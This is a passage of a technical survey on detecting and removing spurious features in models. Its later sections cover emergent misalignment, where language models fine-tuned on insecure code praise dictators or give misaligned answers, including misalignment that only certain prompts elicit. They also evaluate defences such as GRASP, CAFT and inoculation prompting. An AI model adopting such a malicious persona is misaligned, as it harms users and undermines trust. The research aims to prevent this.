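The method has two drawbacks for removing spurious features. The summary $f(R)$ is not an attribute a person can name or inspect. It also keeps any feature that helps predict the outcome, even if that relation would not hold elsewhere.

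### Using the label to correct concept annotations

Bahadori and Heckerman (2021), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, start from annotated concepts that a hidden confounder has contaminated. In one photograph of a cormorant, for instance, the annotator marked the bird's back as green because of the light and reflections. They assume that the label $y$ generates the true concepts $d$, and that the recorded concepts are

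$$c = d + h(u),$$

where $u$ is the hidden context, which also affects the image.

If $u$ is independent of the label, then $\mathbb{E}[c \mid y]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[d \mid y]$ plus a constant. The label can therefore serve as an instrument, a variable that is related to the concepts but not to the confounder. The method has two stages:

1. Replace each annotation by its expected value given the label. For bird species, this is the average annotation for the species.
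2. Train a network to predict these averages from the images, and then predict the label from the network's outputs.

In the cormorant photograph, the annotation for a green back was 1, the species average was 0.12, and the network's corrected value was 0.11. On 11,788 photographs of 200 species, the model's top five predictions included the correct species 49.3% of the time, up from 39.5% without the correction.

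The assumption about $u$ excludes the confounders that matter most here. Suppose that water in the picture adds 0.5 to an annotator's rating of how blue a bird is, and that 95% of waterbirds but only 5% of landbirds appear over water. The average ratings of the two classes then differ by $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, even if the birds are equally blue. The first stage would keep this spurious difference and remove only the variation within each class. Two-stage regression is therefore suited to context that makes concepts noisy without predicting the label.

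### What makes an attribute count as spurious

These methods decide in different ways which attribute to remove or adjust for:

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error contrast | Class labels, enough errors | Concept vectors | Correcting errors adds or removes the concept |
| SHIFT | Sparse autoencoders, a judge | Features to switch off | A person finds the feature irrelevant |
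| Differentiating concepts | Classes of behaviour | One coordinate per concept | None, since it returns every concept that affects behaviour |
| Deconfounder | Treatment and outcome | A summary to adjust for | An assumed causal graph, and prediction of the outcome |
| Two-stage regression | Concept annotations, class labels | Corrected concepts | An assumed causal graph, with a confounder independent of the label |

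A person who knows that the task is to read digits can resolve the mirror-image problem, because they will choose shape whatever the frequencies are. An assumed graph can also resolve it if the graph is right. The model's errors can resolve it only if the audit set differs from the training data.

None of these criteria tests whether the attribute's relation to the label changes between environments. Two papers come closer. *From Training to Deployment* (2026) measures how much a trained model's sensitivity to each feature varies across environments and treats large variation as a sign that the feature is spurious. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) scores single directions by how well they predict the label, minus a penalty for associations that differ between environments, and uses this score to study cases where finding the best direction is computationally hard.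 Both methods start from given input variables, not from features extracted from a network's activations.

The two approaches would be easy to combine if environment labels were available. One could extract candidate concepts by any of these methods, then compare how often each concept agrees with the label in different environments. On Colored MNIST, this rate would vary across environments for a correctly extracted colour concept but stay about the same for a shape concept.

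Such a test would not always replace human judgement. If every environment contained only male professors and female nurses, gender would predict profession perfectly in all of them, so it would pass the test.

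## How extraction errors affect invariance tests and removal

An estimated attribute can replace the confounder in a regression, divide the data into environments, or define a direction to remove. Random errors in the estimate weaken the correction in all three uses. Errors that depend on the task features can do more harm, because the correction then affects those features too.

### A noisy stand-in for the confounder

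In the earlier example of a hidden common cause, $X_1 = U + N$ and $Y = X_1 + U$, where $U$ has variance 1 and the variance of $N$ rises from 1 to 3 between environments. A regression on $X_1$ and $U$ gives $X_1$ its true coefficient of 1 in both. Suppose an extraction method supplies only $\hat U = U + W$, where $W$ is independent noise with variance $v$. The coefficient on $X_1$ is then

$$1 + \frac{1}{1 + \mathrm{Var}(N)\,(1 + 1/v)}.$$

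The excess over 1 remains because $\hat U$ does not fully determine $U$, and $X_1$ provides further information about it. The amount of further information depends on $\mathrm{Var}(N)$, which differs between the environments.

| Variance of the error | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No estimate | 1.500 | 1.250 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 1.333 | 1.143 | 0.190 |
| 0.25 | 1.167 | 1.063 | 0.104 |
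| 0.01 | 1.010 | 1.003 | 0.007 |

With an error variance of 0.25, the gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.10. If all the variables are Gaussian, a test at the 5% level needs about 140 observations per environment to have an 80% chance of detecting this gap. It needs about 55 without any estimate of $U$, and about 2,400 when the error variance is 0.01. The method may therefore accept the set $\{X_1, \hat U\}$, which correctly includes $X_1$, in a study of moderate size, but reject it and return nothing in a larger one.

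ICP's guarantee fails here because it requires the true causes to pass the test, and no set containing $\hat U$ instead of $U$ is exactly invariant. The failure should at least lead ICP to miss causes rather than select false ones. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (2017) reports that hidden variables usually reduce detection power, provided that the data contain no coincidental independences.

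The same problem occurs in ordinary regression. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) found that tests that control for a noisily measured confounder can produce false positives almost 100% of the time when samples are large and the measurements are moderately reliable. They also found that moderate reliability could be worse than low reliability, so controlling for a mediocre estimate of the confounder could be worse than not controlling for it at all.

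Zoh, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors*, trace that last result to an arbitrary constraint, namely that the measurements of the exposure and of the confounder are equally reliable. They consider an exposure $X$ that has no effect on $Y$. Let $\gamma$ and $\beta$ be the confounder's correlations with $X$ and $Y$, and let $\alpha^2$ be the reliability of its measurement, the share of the variance that is not error. After controlling for the measurement, the correlation between $X$ and $Y$ is

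$$\frac{\beta\gamma(1-\alpha^2)}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha^2\beta^2)(1-\alpha^2\gamma^2)}}.$$

In this model, the remaining spurious association shrinks steadily as the reliability of $\hat U$ rises, but it disappears only when the estimate is perfect. With $\beta = \gamma = 0.7$, it falls from 0.49 at zero reliability to 0.16 at a reliability of 0.8, which corresponds to an error variance of 0.25.

Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder*, prove that two independent proxies for a confounder can identify a causal effect even if nobody knows how noisy the proxies are. The proxies must satisfy a rank condition, which roughly means that they distinguish the confounder's values well enough. With only one proxy, even a more accurate one, Miao and colleagues can test whether there is any effect but not determine its size.

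In the example, suppose $\hat U_1 = U + W_1$ and $\hat U_2 = U + W_2$ have independent errors. Instead of running an ordinary regression, we can choose $b$ and $d$ so that $Y - bX_1 - d\hat U_1$ is uncorrelated with $X_1$ and with $\hat U_2$. The only solution, $b = d = 1$, is the same in both environments and leaves the residual $-W_1$. However, two probes trained on the same activations would probably share much of their error, and the second adds nothing if they share all of it.

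Using many proxies together can also help. *Causal Inference in Possibly Nonlinear Factor Models* (2020) simulates 250 noisy measurements of one confounder, each with an error variance of 1, and warns that methods which select only a few of them leave a bias that does not vanish. If we again assume independent errors, averaging 10 such measurements in the example above would leave a gap of 0.054 between the environments, and averaging all 250 would leave a gap of 0.003.

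The errors may also change between environments, which can bias the estimate from Rothenhäusler and colleagues' causal Dantzig. Suppose a method extracts $X_1$ perfectly in environment 1 but adds noise of variance 1 in environment 2. The ratio of differences becomes $(5-3)/(5-2) = 0.67$ instead of 1. An extractor developed at one hospital could easily be noisier at another.

### Wrong environment labels

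Suppose two environments of equal size have agreement rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ between a feature and the label, and a method assigns a random fraction $r$ of each to the wrong group. The first group's rate becomes $(1-r)p_1 + rp_2$ and the second's $(1-r)p_2 + rp_1$. The difference between them is

$$(1-2r)(p_2 - p_1).$$

In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label at rates of 0.8 and 0.9 in the two groups. If a random fraction $r = 0.3$ of examples is assigned to the wrong group, these rates become 0.83 and 0.87. Shape still agrees with the label 75% of the time in both groups, so random errors do not make it look unstable. They only shrink the difference in colour's rates to 0.4 times its original size, so detecting it takes roughly six times as much data.

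IRMv1 also needs a larger penalty weight, because the derivatives in its penalty shrink by the same factor, $1-2r$, and the penalty squares them. With correct environments, the shape rule has a lower objective than the ERM solution once $\lambda$ exceeds about 62. At $r = 0.3$ the threshold is about 390, and at $r = 0.5$ no value of $\lambda$ is enough because the two groups have the same distribution.

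*Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) tries to limit the effect of extraction errors by weighting each inferred environment by the average confidence of its assignments. This reduces the influence of a poorly defined environment, especially early in training. The weighting would not help in the example, because both groups are equally noisy and would receive equal weights.

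Much smaller errors are dangerous if they depend on whether shape matches the label. Suppose a method's only mistake is to put 20% of the environment 1 images whose shape doesn't match the label into environment 2. Only 2.5% of all images are in the wrong group, but shape agrees with the label 78.9% of the time in the first group and 71.4% in the second. That gap is almost as large as the one for colour (80% and 89.5%). Methods such as EIIL and XRM, which use a model's errors to assign groups, could make this kind of mistake when the reference model has partly learned shape.

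### Erasing a slightly wrong direction

Let $v$ be the true direction of an attribute and $\hat v$ the estimated one, both of length 1. Projecting out $\hat v$ leaves a part of $v$ with length

$$\sqrt{1 - (v \cdot \hat v)^2}.$$

If the estimated attribute direction has a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction $v$, projecting out the estimate leaves 44% of the attribute's length. A fixed classifier will respond less to the attribute, but a refitted one can restore it by multiplying what is left by 2.3, limited only by noise. Suppose the means of two equally common attribute groups lie four standard deviations apart along $v$, with the same Gaussian noise in every direction. A linear probe identifies the group 97.7% of the time before the projection and 81% of the time afterwards. Reducing that accuracy to 55% would require a cosine of about 0.998.

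The same formula gives the damage to the task. If the deleted direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the task direction, 80% of the task direction's length survives. The loss of length matters less than the mixing that comes with it. Let a representation be $(z, y)$, where $z$ is the attribute, $y$ is the task feature, and the two are independent with variance 1. Projecting out $\hat v = (0.8, 0.6)$ gives

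$$(z, y) \mapsto (0.36z - 0.48y,\ 0.64y - 0.48z).$$

Both new coordinates are multiples of $0.8y - 0.6z$, so no later step can separate the attribute from the task. A fixed classifier that takes only the second coordinate as input did not depend on the attribute before the erasure, but now does, with a negative sign.

Whether an estimate tilts this way depends on its errors. LEACE deletes the covariance between the representation and the attribute label. If the attribute has two values and each label is wrong with probability $r$, regardless of the representation, this covariance shrinks by the factor $1-2r$ but keeps its direction, so LEACE still deletes the right direction, apart from sampling error. But if a background detector mistakes webbed feet for water, its labels covary with the bird, and the deleted direction tilts towards the task.

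### Why probes absorb task features

A probe often has this tilt even when it is trained on perfect attribute labels. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, under conditions that favour the probe. In their setting, the representation stores the concept and the task in separate coordinates, and the concept's own coordinates predict it with 100% accuracy, so the probe gains no accuracy by using the task coordinates.

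Their lemma concerns max-margin probes, which maximise the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest examples. If the task coordinates also separate the concept's values among the examples nearest to the boundary of the concept-only probe, the max-margin probe gives the task coordinates some weight.

Suppose the nearest examples on either side of the decision boundary are $(1, 0.5)$ and $(-1, -0.5)$, with the concept in the first coordinate, and all others are much further away. The pure concept probe has a margin of 1. A probe along $(1, 0.5)$ has a margin of 1.12, so max-margin training selects it. Its cosine with the concept direction is 0.89, and projecting it out leaves 45% of the concept direction's length. In general, tilting the probe by a small angle reduces the margin in proportion to the square of the angle but increases it in proportion to the angle, so some tilt always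 increases the margin overall.

Kumar and colleagues derive consequences for two families of erasers:

- **Iterative projection.** The first step of INLP either mixes concept and task features or, if the probe ignores the concept coordinates, damages only the task. Later projections cannot undo this. Each informative projection also shortens the representation, so enough of them can destroy everything in it.
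- **Adversarial training.** Some encoder that keeps concept features gives the adversary exactly the same accuracy as the ideal encoder and gives the task classifier a larger margin. Under further assumptions about the examples near the boundary, the combined training objective prefers this worse encoder.

The theorems assume a frozen representation and linear classifiers. To test whether the failures occur without these assumptions, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on three tasks: detecting contradictions, with negation words as the concept; detecting whether a tweet mentions another user, with gender as the concept; and classifying a tweet's sentiment, with race as the concept. A fourth, artificial task was to detect number words, with sentence length as the concept. Kumar and colleagues varied the share of examples in which the task label and the concept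 label matched.

The INLP experiment started with a clean classifier, trained only on examples with a single value of the concept so that the concept could not help it predict the label. A good removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged. On the contradiction task, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of association between concept and label except zero. On the two Twitter tasks, accuracy fell below 60%. On the artificial task, it reached 50% at every level of association, and did so sooner when the association was stronger.

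Stopping early did not solve the problem. On the artificial task with labels matching 80% of the time, accuracy first dropped at about the seventh projection. By then, changing a sentence's length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it did before any erasure.

Adversarial training reduced reliance on negation words but left much of it in place, and it did not significantly improve results on the other tasks. On the contradiction task, it also made a clean classifier start using the concept. The adversary's accuracy was a poor measure of success because it leveled off near the share of examples whose task and concept labels match. The task features alone predict the concept that well, so accuracy would level off there even after perfect removal.

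These results also weaken the common argument that a model relied on a concept if erasing the concept lowers task accuracy. Amnesic probing, which erases concepts with INLP, is based on this argument. But erasure also lowered the accuracy of the clean classifiers, which did not rely on the concept.

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that all probe-based removal methods fail in similar ways. LEACE trains no probe, so the lemma does not apply to it, but the covariance it deletes also includes task features when concept and task are associated. Estimating the direction among examples with the same task label, as TC-LEACE does, avoids much of the tilt toward task features for both probes and LEACE, if the attribute varies among those examples.

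### Removal with estimated labels

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared removal using true attribute labels with removal using estimated ones on the same image classifiers. To estimate the labels, they computed which features each prediction relied on, grouped images with similar patterns, and labeled the groups by hand. In most of their datasets, the attribute matched the class 98% of the time in one or both classes, and each rare combination of class and attribute had only eight training and two validation images.

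Of the two methods in the table, one projects out the attribute's direction and the other fine-tunes the model with a penalty on its sensitivity to that direction. Both used a direction estimated within a single class. Each accuracy is an average over the four combinations of class and attribute, first with true labels and then with estimated ones. The second column gives the share of correct attribute labels in the worst of the four estimated groups.

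| Task and spurious attribute | Worst label accuracy | Uncorrected | Projection | Sensitivity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness (both classes) | 81.8% | 51.1% | 78.6% → 76.1% | 79.6% → 86.8% |
| Squares, background brightness (one class) | 98.4% | 68.1% | 85.2% → 76.2% | 92.4% → 90.4% |
| Smiling, watermark | 20.0% | 51.3% | 65.9% → 64.6% | 68.7% → 57.0% |
| Cancer, hospital's colour cast | 64.5% | 75.4% | 81.5% → 76.5% | 75.1% → 75.8% |
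| Ovarian follicles, size | 63.4% | 72.5% | 76.6% → 78.3% | 79.8% → 68.8% |

Estimated labels usually gave worse results, and on the follicles the classifier did worse with the sensitivity penalty than with no correction. But the changes do not closely follow label accuracy. On the first task, where almost all the labels were correct, the penalty did 7 points better with the estimated labels. Delzer and Bender attribute such swings mainly to model selection, since an accuracy measured on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Differences of a few points are therefore not reliable evidence of the effects of label errors.

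The table also omits the worst extraction failures. For four of nine dataset versions, Delzer and Bender could not obtain usable labels, although they knew what they were looking for. In one set of tissue images, the grouping picked out a black bar covering part of some pictures instead of the colour cast. In photographs of blond and dark-haired people, the groups matched background colour instead of gender. The bar and the background colour may both be real spurious features, but removing them would not have removed the intended ones.

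### Features that share a direction

Even a direction extracted without error causes problems if the network uses it for more than one feature. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) study this in an autoencoder that compresses 16 features into four numbers and reconstructs them. In the extreme case, features A and B point in opposite directions along one axis. Networks also learn this arrangement without having it imposed. It appeared in 116 of 240 trained networks when A and B never occurred together.

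A linear map can delete direction B and keep direction A intact unless the two directions are identical or opposite. If the cosine between them is $\rho$, the map must stretch some other direction by at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is 1.25 for $\rho = 0.6$ and 2.3 for $\rho = 0.9$. This stretching can also enlarge any part of B that remains because its direction was estimated inaccurately.

A nonlinear output can. Samanta and colleagues compared several interventions on 30 networks with A and B on one axis. The AUROC is for detecting B from its output:

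| Intervention | AUROC for B | Squared error for A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Project out B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Train B's output towards zero, encoder fixed | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

Training the output only pushed B's signal below the threshold at which the output unit becomes active. This looks like the best solution because B seems to disappear and A is unharmed. In a larger set of 100 such networks, restoring a single number, the bias of B's output, raised the AUROC from 0.505 to 0.815.

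B was suppressed more thoroughly when the encoder could also change. The length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, restoring the bias no longer helped, and a linear probe scored 0.511. Decision trees still detected B with an AUROC of 0.722, down from 0.931, until the researchers added a little noise. Training only the other 15 outputs had almost the same effect as training all 16, because B's signal interfered with the reconstruction of the other features. This mechanism depends on B being independent of the other features. A spurious attribute correlates with the task, so training would favor keeping it.

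The experiment uses a tiny network with known features, and restoring the bias requires a saved copy of the earlier model. It is good evidence that a model can retain an attribute that no longer affects its output, but not that large language models suppress attributes in the same way.

### Checking a removal without attribute labels

The most obvious check, training a new probe for the estimated attribute after erasure, can detect a faulty eraser but not a wrong estimate. It is almost circular because it relies on the same estimate as the erasure. In the example with a cosine of 0.9, this probe would perform at chance, while a probe trained on the true labels would reach 81%.

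Comparing two independent estimates gives more information. Suppose two extractions from separate data each have a cosine of 0.9 with the true direction. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, independent errors are nearly orthogonal, so the two estimates have a cosine of about $0.9^2 = 0.81$ with each other. Their agreement can therefore be used to estimate their accuracy. This check fails when the errors are shared, since two probes that have picked up the same task features may agree almost perfectly.

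Overall accuracy on held-out data can be badly misleading. Before any correction, Delzer and Bender's classifier for the first task in the table scored 97.5% on validation data with the same spurious correlation and 51.1% on balanced test data. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that average validation accuracy can be enough to select a robust model, but only if the validation data resemble the test data. Improved accuracy also doesn't show what the method removed. For example, the gains on CelebA in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* came from removing concepts that matched gender only weakly.

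Kumar and colleagues recommend the test they used in their experiments, which checks whether an eraser makes a clean classifier, one that ignores the attribute, start to depend on it. They needed concept labels to train the clean classifier. Without those labels, one could train it on data from a source where the attribute is known to be constant, such as a single camera. The test detects damage caused by erasure but not incomplete removal, so an eraser that does nothing passes. Their other measure, the spuriousness score, compares a classifier's accuracy with a clean classifier's on examples that break the correlation, so it requires both task and attribute labels.

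Edited inputs test the model's behaviour directly, without anyone having to name the attribute in advance. A generator makes a small change to an image that flips the classifier's prediction, and a person judges whether the true class has changed as well. Feedback accuracy, Delzer and Bender's term for the share of cases in which it has, should approach 100% as the classifier stops using spurious features. Delzer and Bender used this measure to decide when to stop a correction method that adds the misleading edits to the training data. The method had the best average accuracy in six of nine cases, but on one version of the cancer images, average accuracy stayed at 75.4% and accuracy on the worst combination fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Feedback accuracy also depends on the judge, which in these experiments was a model trained on balanced data, and on the generator, which may never produce an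 edit that reveals the problem.

A final test is to try to recover the attribute by refitting later layers or restoring old parameters. Success shows that the removal was superficial, but failure may only mean that the attempt was too weak. The test also needs inputs that lack the attribute. When Samanta and colleagues replaced B's suppressed output with the absolute value of its hidden score, the output rose strongly, but more so for inputs without B, and the AUROC was 0.159.

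## Finding and blocking a spurious attribute during fine-tuning

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues look for a latent attribute in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. Their method, GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns), then repeats the fine-tuning while blocking the changes associated with that attribute. It needs the pretrained model and the fine-tuning dataset, but no attribute labels or environments.

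### Emergent misalignment as confounding

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as praise for dictators, 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a larger set of questions fixed in advance.

In Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' account, the instruction used to generate the dataset is a confounder of the task $T$ and a malicious persona $S$. To explain why examples of code affect answers about history, they write the answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as an average over the personas $p$ that the model could adopt:

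$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(y \mid x, p)\, P(p \mid x).$$

The persona a pretrained model adopts depends on the prompt. Every fine-tuning example comes from the same persona, so fine-tuning makes that persona more likely. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that this happens for all prompts.

Their main evidence is that the version of the dataset with a stated educational purpose did not cause broad misalignment. But in *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 trained on this version gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when questions were wrapped in text resembling the training prompts, though it gave almost none to the standard questions. For GPT-4o, the figure with the wrapped questions was only 0.3%. The stated purpose matters, as the confounding account predicts, but the shift in persona can be limited to certain prompts.

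*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises work that offers another explanation for the breadth of the misalignment. In that work, optimisation favours a generally misaligned model because it is a more stable solution with a lower loss than a model that misbehaves only in code. The two explanations are compatible, but the second gives less reason to expect the dataset's history to determine the outcome.

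### The three stages

GRASP uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction $\Delta W$ of low rank, such as 32. A singular value decomposition writes this correction as a sum of simple parts, from largest to smallest:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \cdots$$

In each part, $v_j$ is a direction in the layer's input and $u_j$ is the direction the layer adds to its output in response.

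1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and keep the final $\Delta W$ for each matrix.
2. Compute the top pair of singular vectors, $u_1$ and $v_1$, for each matrix.
3. Discard the first fine-tune and start again from the pretrained model. At every step, replace each matrix's gradient $g$ with $g - (u_1^\top g\, v_1)\, u_1 v_1^\top$.

The last stage keeps $u_1^\top W v_1$ close to its pretrained value. Suppose this value is 0.3 and ordinary fine-tuning raises it to 1.5. GRASP would keep it near 0.3, while deleting the component would set it to 0. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe GRASP's approach as removing the correlation and keeping the attribute. Keeping the attribute can be useful because a model that reviews code for security flaws, for example, may need to represent malicious intent.

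The constraint is only approximate, because the optimiser, AdamW, rescales the gradients after the projection. In a check on one model with 196 adapted matrices, the component that GRASP is meant to block made up, on average, 72% of the length of the ordinary update and 1.5% of the update with GRASP.

### What the theorems assume and prove

The theorems split the gradient of each training example into a spurious part and a task part, $g_i = g_i^S + g_i^T$, and make three assumptions:

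1. **The spurious part always points the same way.** It equals $\alpha_i u_S v_S^\top$, where only the positive strength $\alpha_i$ varies between examples. Its average is $\bar\alpha$.
2. **The task is varied.** The average task gradient $\mu_T$ is spread about equally over $r_T$ directions. For insecure code, these might correspond to different kinds of vulnerability. Individual examples add independent noise of size at most about $\tau$.
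3. **The spurious part outweighs the task part.** $\bar\alpha$ is much larger than both $\|\mu_T\|$ and $\tau/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of examples.

The first theorem states that the top singular vectors then approximate the spurious directions:

$$|u_1 \cdot u_S|\,|v_1 \cdot v_S| \ge 1 - \frac{2\|\mu_T\|}{\bar\alpha\sqrt{r_T}} - O\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\bar\alpha\sqrt N}\right).$$

More data reduces the last term, which comes from noise, but not the middle term, which comes from the task. The proof treats $\Delta W$ as proportional to the sum of the examples' gradients.

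Suppose the spurious part has strength 3 and the task has strength 1 in each of 16 other directions, all at right angles. The task is larger overall, with a total length of $\sqrt{16} = 4$, but the top singular vectors still belong to the spurious part. If the whole task lay in a single direction, the top singular vectors would belong to the task, and GRASP would block it. The spurious part therefore has to be stronger than the strongest single task direction, rather than the whole task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues use this weaker condition when they extend the theorem to attributes that occupy several directions.

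According to the second theorem, the projection removes nearly all of the spurious part of later gradients and at most about $1/\sqrt{r_T}$ of the average task gradient, or a quarter with 16 task directions. The theorem assumes that the persona keeps the same direction throughout training, so it does not cover the case where the model learns to express the persona in another way.

The argument depends most on the third assumption. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues defend it by splitting the training loss into the surprise of the task, $-\log p(T)$, and the surprise of the persona given the task, $-\log p(S \mid T)$. A pretrained model assigns low probability to someone who writes code hiding malicious intent, so the second term should produce large gradients. It assigns high probability to a teacher showing students flawed code, which would explain the educational result. This is plausible, but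 they did not measure the two parts of the gradient separately.

If the assumption fails, the bound guarantees nothing, which the paper calls "a feature, not a bug". But the algorithm still blocks the top direction in every matrix, whatever that direction represents. The paper recommends checking for a gap between the first singular value and the rest. The first was on average 2.3 times the second in the medical experiment and 2.8 times in the political one. Without the same figures for a fine-tune on clean data, we can't tell whether such a gap indicates a spurious attribute or is common in LoRA updates.

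### Concept ablation fine-tuning

The main alternative is concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025. They first find candidate directions in the model's activations, using either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis (which finds the directions of greatest variation), and select the unwanted ones by interpreting them. During fine-tuning, they project each unwanted direction $v$ out of the activations $h$ at chosen layers:

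$$h \mapsto h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

The model has to learn the task without these directions, so strengthening them would do little to reduce the training loss. CAFT switches off the projection after training. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* reports that CAFT reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in one model and sixfold in another.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that ablation removes the attribute itself. The objection applies fully to ablation at test time, but CAFT removes the attribute only during training, so the final model can use it again. The more important difference in practice is that someone must recognise the unwanted concept before CAFT can remove it.

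Inoculation prompting requires the same knowledge but changes only the training data. It adds a prompt describing the unwanted trait to each training example, so that the model associates the trait with that prompt. The trait can return when the prompt is used again. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) calls inoculation prompting the leading defence against emergent misalignment.

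### Results on code, medicine and politics

In the first experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model with 32 billion parameters on the insecure-code dataset. The task score is the share of completions on 1,000 new coding prompts that are vulnerable, and it was 39.9% before fine-tuning. Misalignment is the share of misaligned answers to general questions, after filtering out incoherent answers. The "labelled direction" comes from activations on answers that a judge labelled as aligned or misaligned. It replaces GRASP's own direction in the gradient projection.

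| Method | Misaligned | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

Without the filter, misalignment fell from 59.1% to 0.0%, but this comparison is misleading because most of the 59.1% evidently consists of answers that the filter rejects. Betley and colleagues reported 4.7% for this model, close to the filtered 4.0%. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that scores for identical outputs change substantially with the judge and the threshold.

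GRASP had the lowest misalignment and, after three epochs (passes through the data), nearly the full task score. Its lead over the better version of CAFT is less certain, because 0.5% of 800 answers would be four misaligned answers, too few to distinguish reliably from none. The labelled direction worked after one epoch but not after two, which Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute to the model learning other directions for the persona. GRASP did not relapse in this way.

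The other two experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The training data for the medical experiment was 7,049 conversations containing subtly bad advice. The task score, from 0 to 5, measures how closely the model's medical answers follow the instructions used to generate that advice, so a high score means convincingly bad advice. The training data for the political experiment was 3,407 Reddit documents about finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. Its two measures were the change in the probability of right-leaning text on other political topics and a score from 0 to 5 for the substance of the model's financial advice. Both ablation baselines use the directions that GRASP found.

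| Method | Medical: misaligned | Medical: task | Political: drift | Financial: substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | – | 0 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 | +0.137 | 0.77 |
| Ablation during training | 1.3% | 2.85 | +0.123 | 0.87 |
| Ablation at test time | 0.3% | 1.18 | +0.080 | 0.82 |
| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 | +0.061 | 0.99 |

On the medical data, GRASP removed most of the misalignment without hurting task performance, but ablation during training had a clearly higher task score. Which method is better depends on how one weighs misalignment against task score. Ablation at test time led the model to refuse 65 of 800 general questions, compared with 10 for GRASP.

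GRASP was the best of the four fine-tuned models on both political measures. But the model gave more substantial financial advice before fine-tuning, and had no drift. Judged by its financial advice, the model learned little useful from the dataset, so the experiment is a weak test of whether GRASP preserves what a model learns about the intended task.

### Could weaker training explain the results?

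Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not test what happens when GRASP blocks a random direction or any other direction of similar importance. The top component accounts for about 60% of the variance of the ordinary update in the two small models, so blocking it might help simply because the model learns less. The political results fit this explanation, since both measures moved partway back to the pretrained model's values.

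Less learning alone would not explain the high task score on insecure code unless models learn the task before they become misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that they do. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and only two became misaligned with both random seeds. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, training could have stopped before misalignment appeared, with at least 90% of the task already learned. GRASP's clean result after three epochs is some evidence that it does more than delay misalignment, but comparing it with early stopping would be a better test.

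This order of events is also some evidence against the third assumption. If the persona dominated the gradient from the beginning, it should appear early. However, behaviour can lag behind changes in the weights, so the timing does not refute the assumption.

Raising the LoRA rank is another easy alternative. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* found that the share of misaligned answers after training on insecure code fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 1.3% at rank 64. Its proposed explanation is that a small update has to reuse an existing persona, while a larger one has enough capacity to learn the narrow task separately.

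GRASP's evaluation may also have missed misalignment that only some prompts elicit. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but 25.0% were misaligned when a system prompt asked it to format its answers as Python strings. The same test would be easy to run on a GRASP model.

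### Evidence from related interventions

No independent replication of GRASP appears to have been published by early December 2026. The closest test is *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). Nadaf took a 14-billion-parameter model that had not been fine-tuned for misalignment and compared its activations on identical text attributed to a reckless speaker and to a careful one. The differences gave a small set of persona directions, which Nadaf then blocked during fine-tuning on bad advice.

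Projecting these directions out of the activations, much as CAFT does, reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while projecting out random directions left it at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on, so the intervention may have removed the model's ability to play any bad character. Projecting the same directions out of the weight gradients left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the projection.

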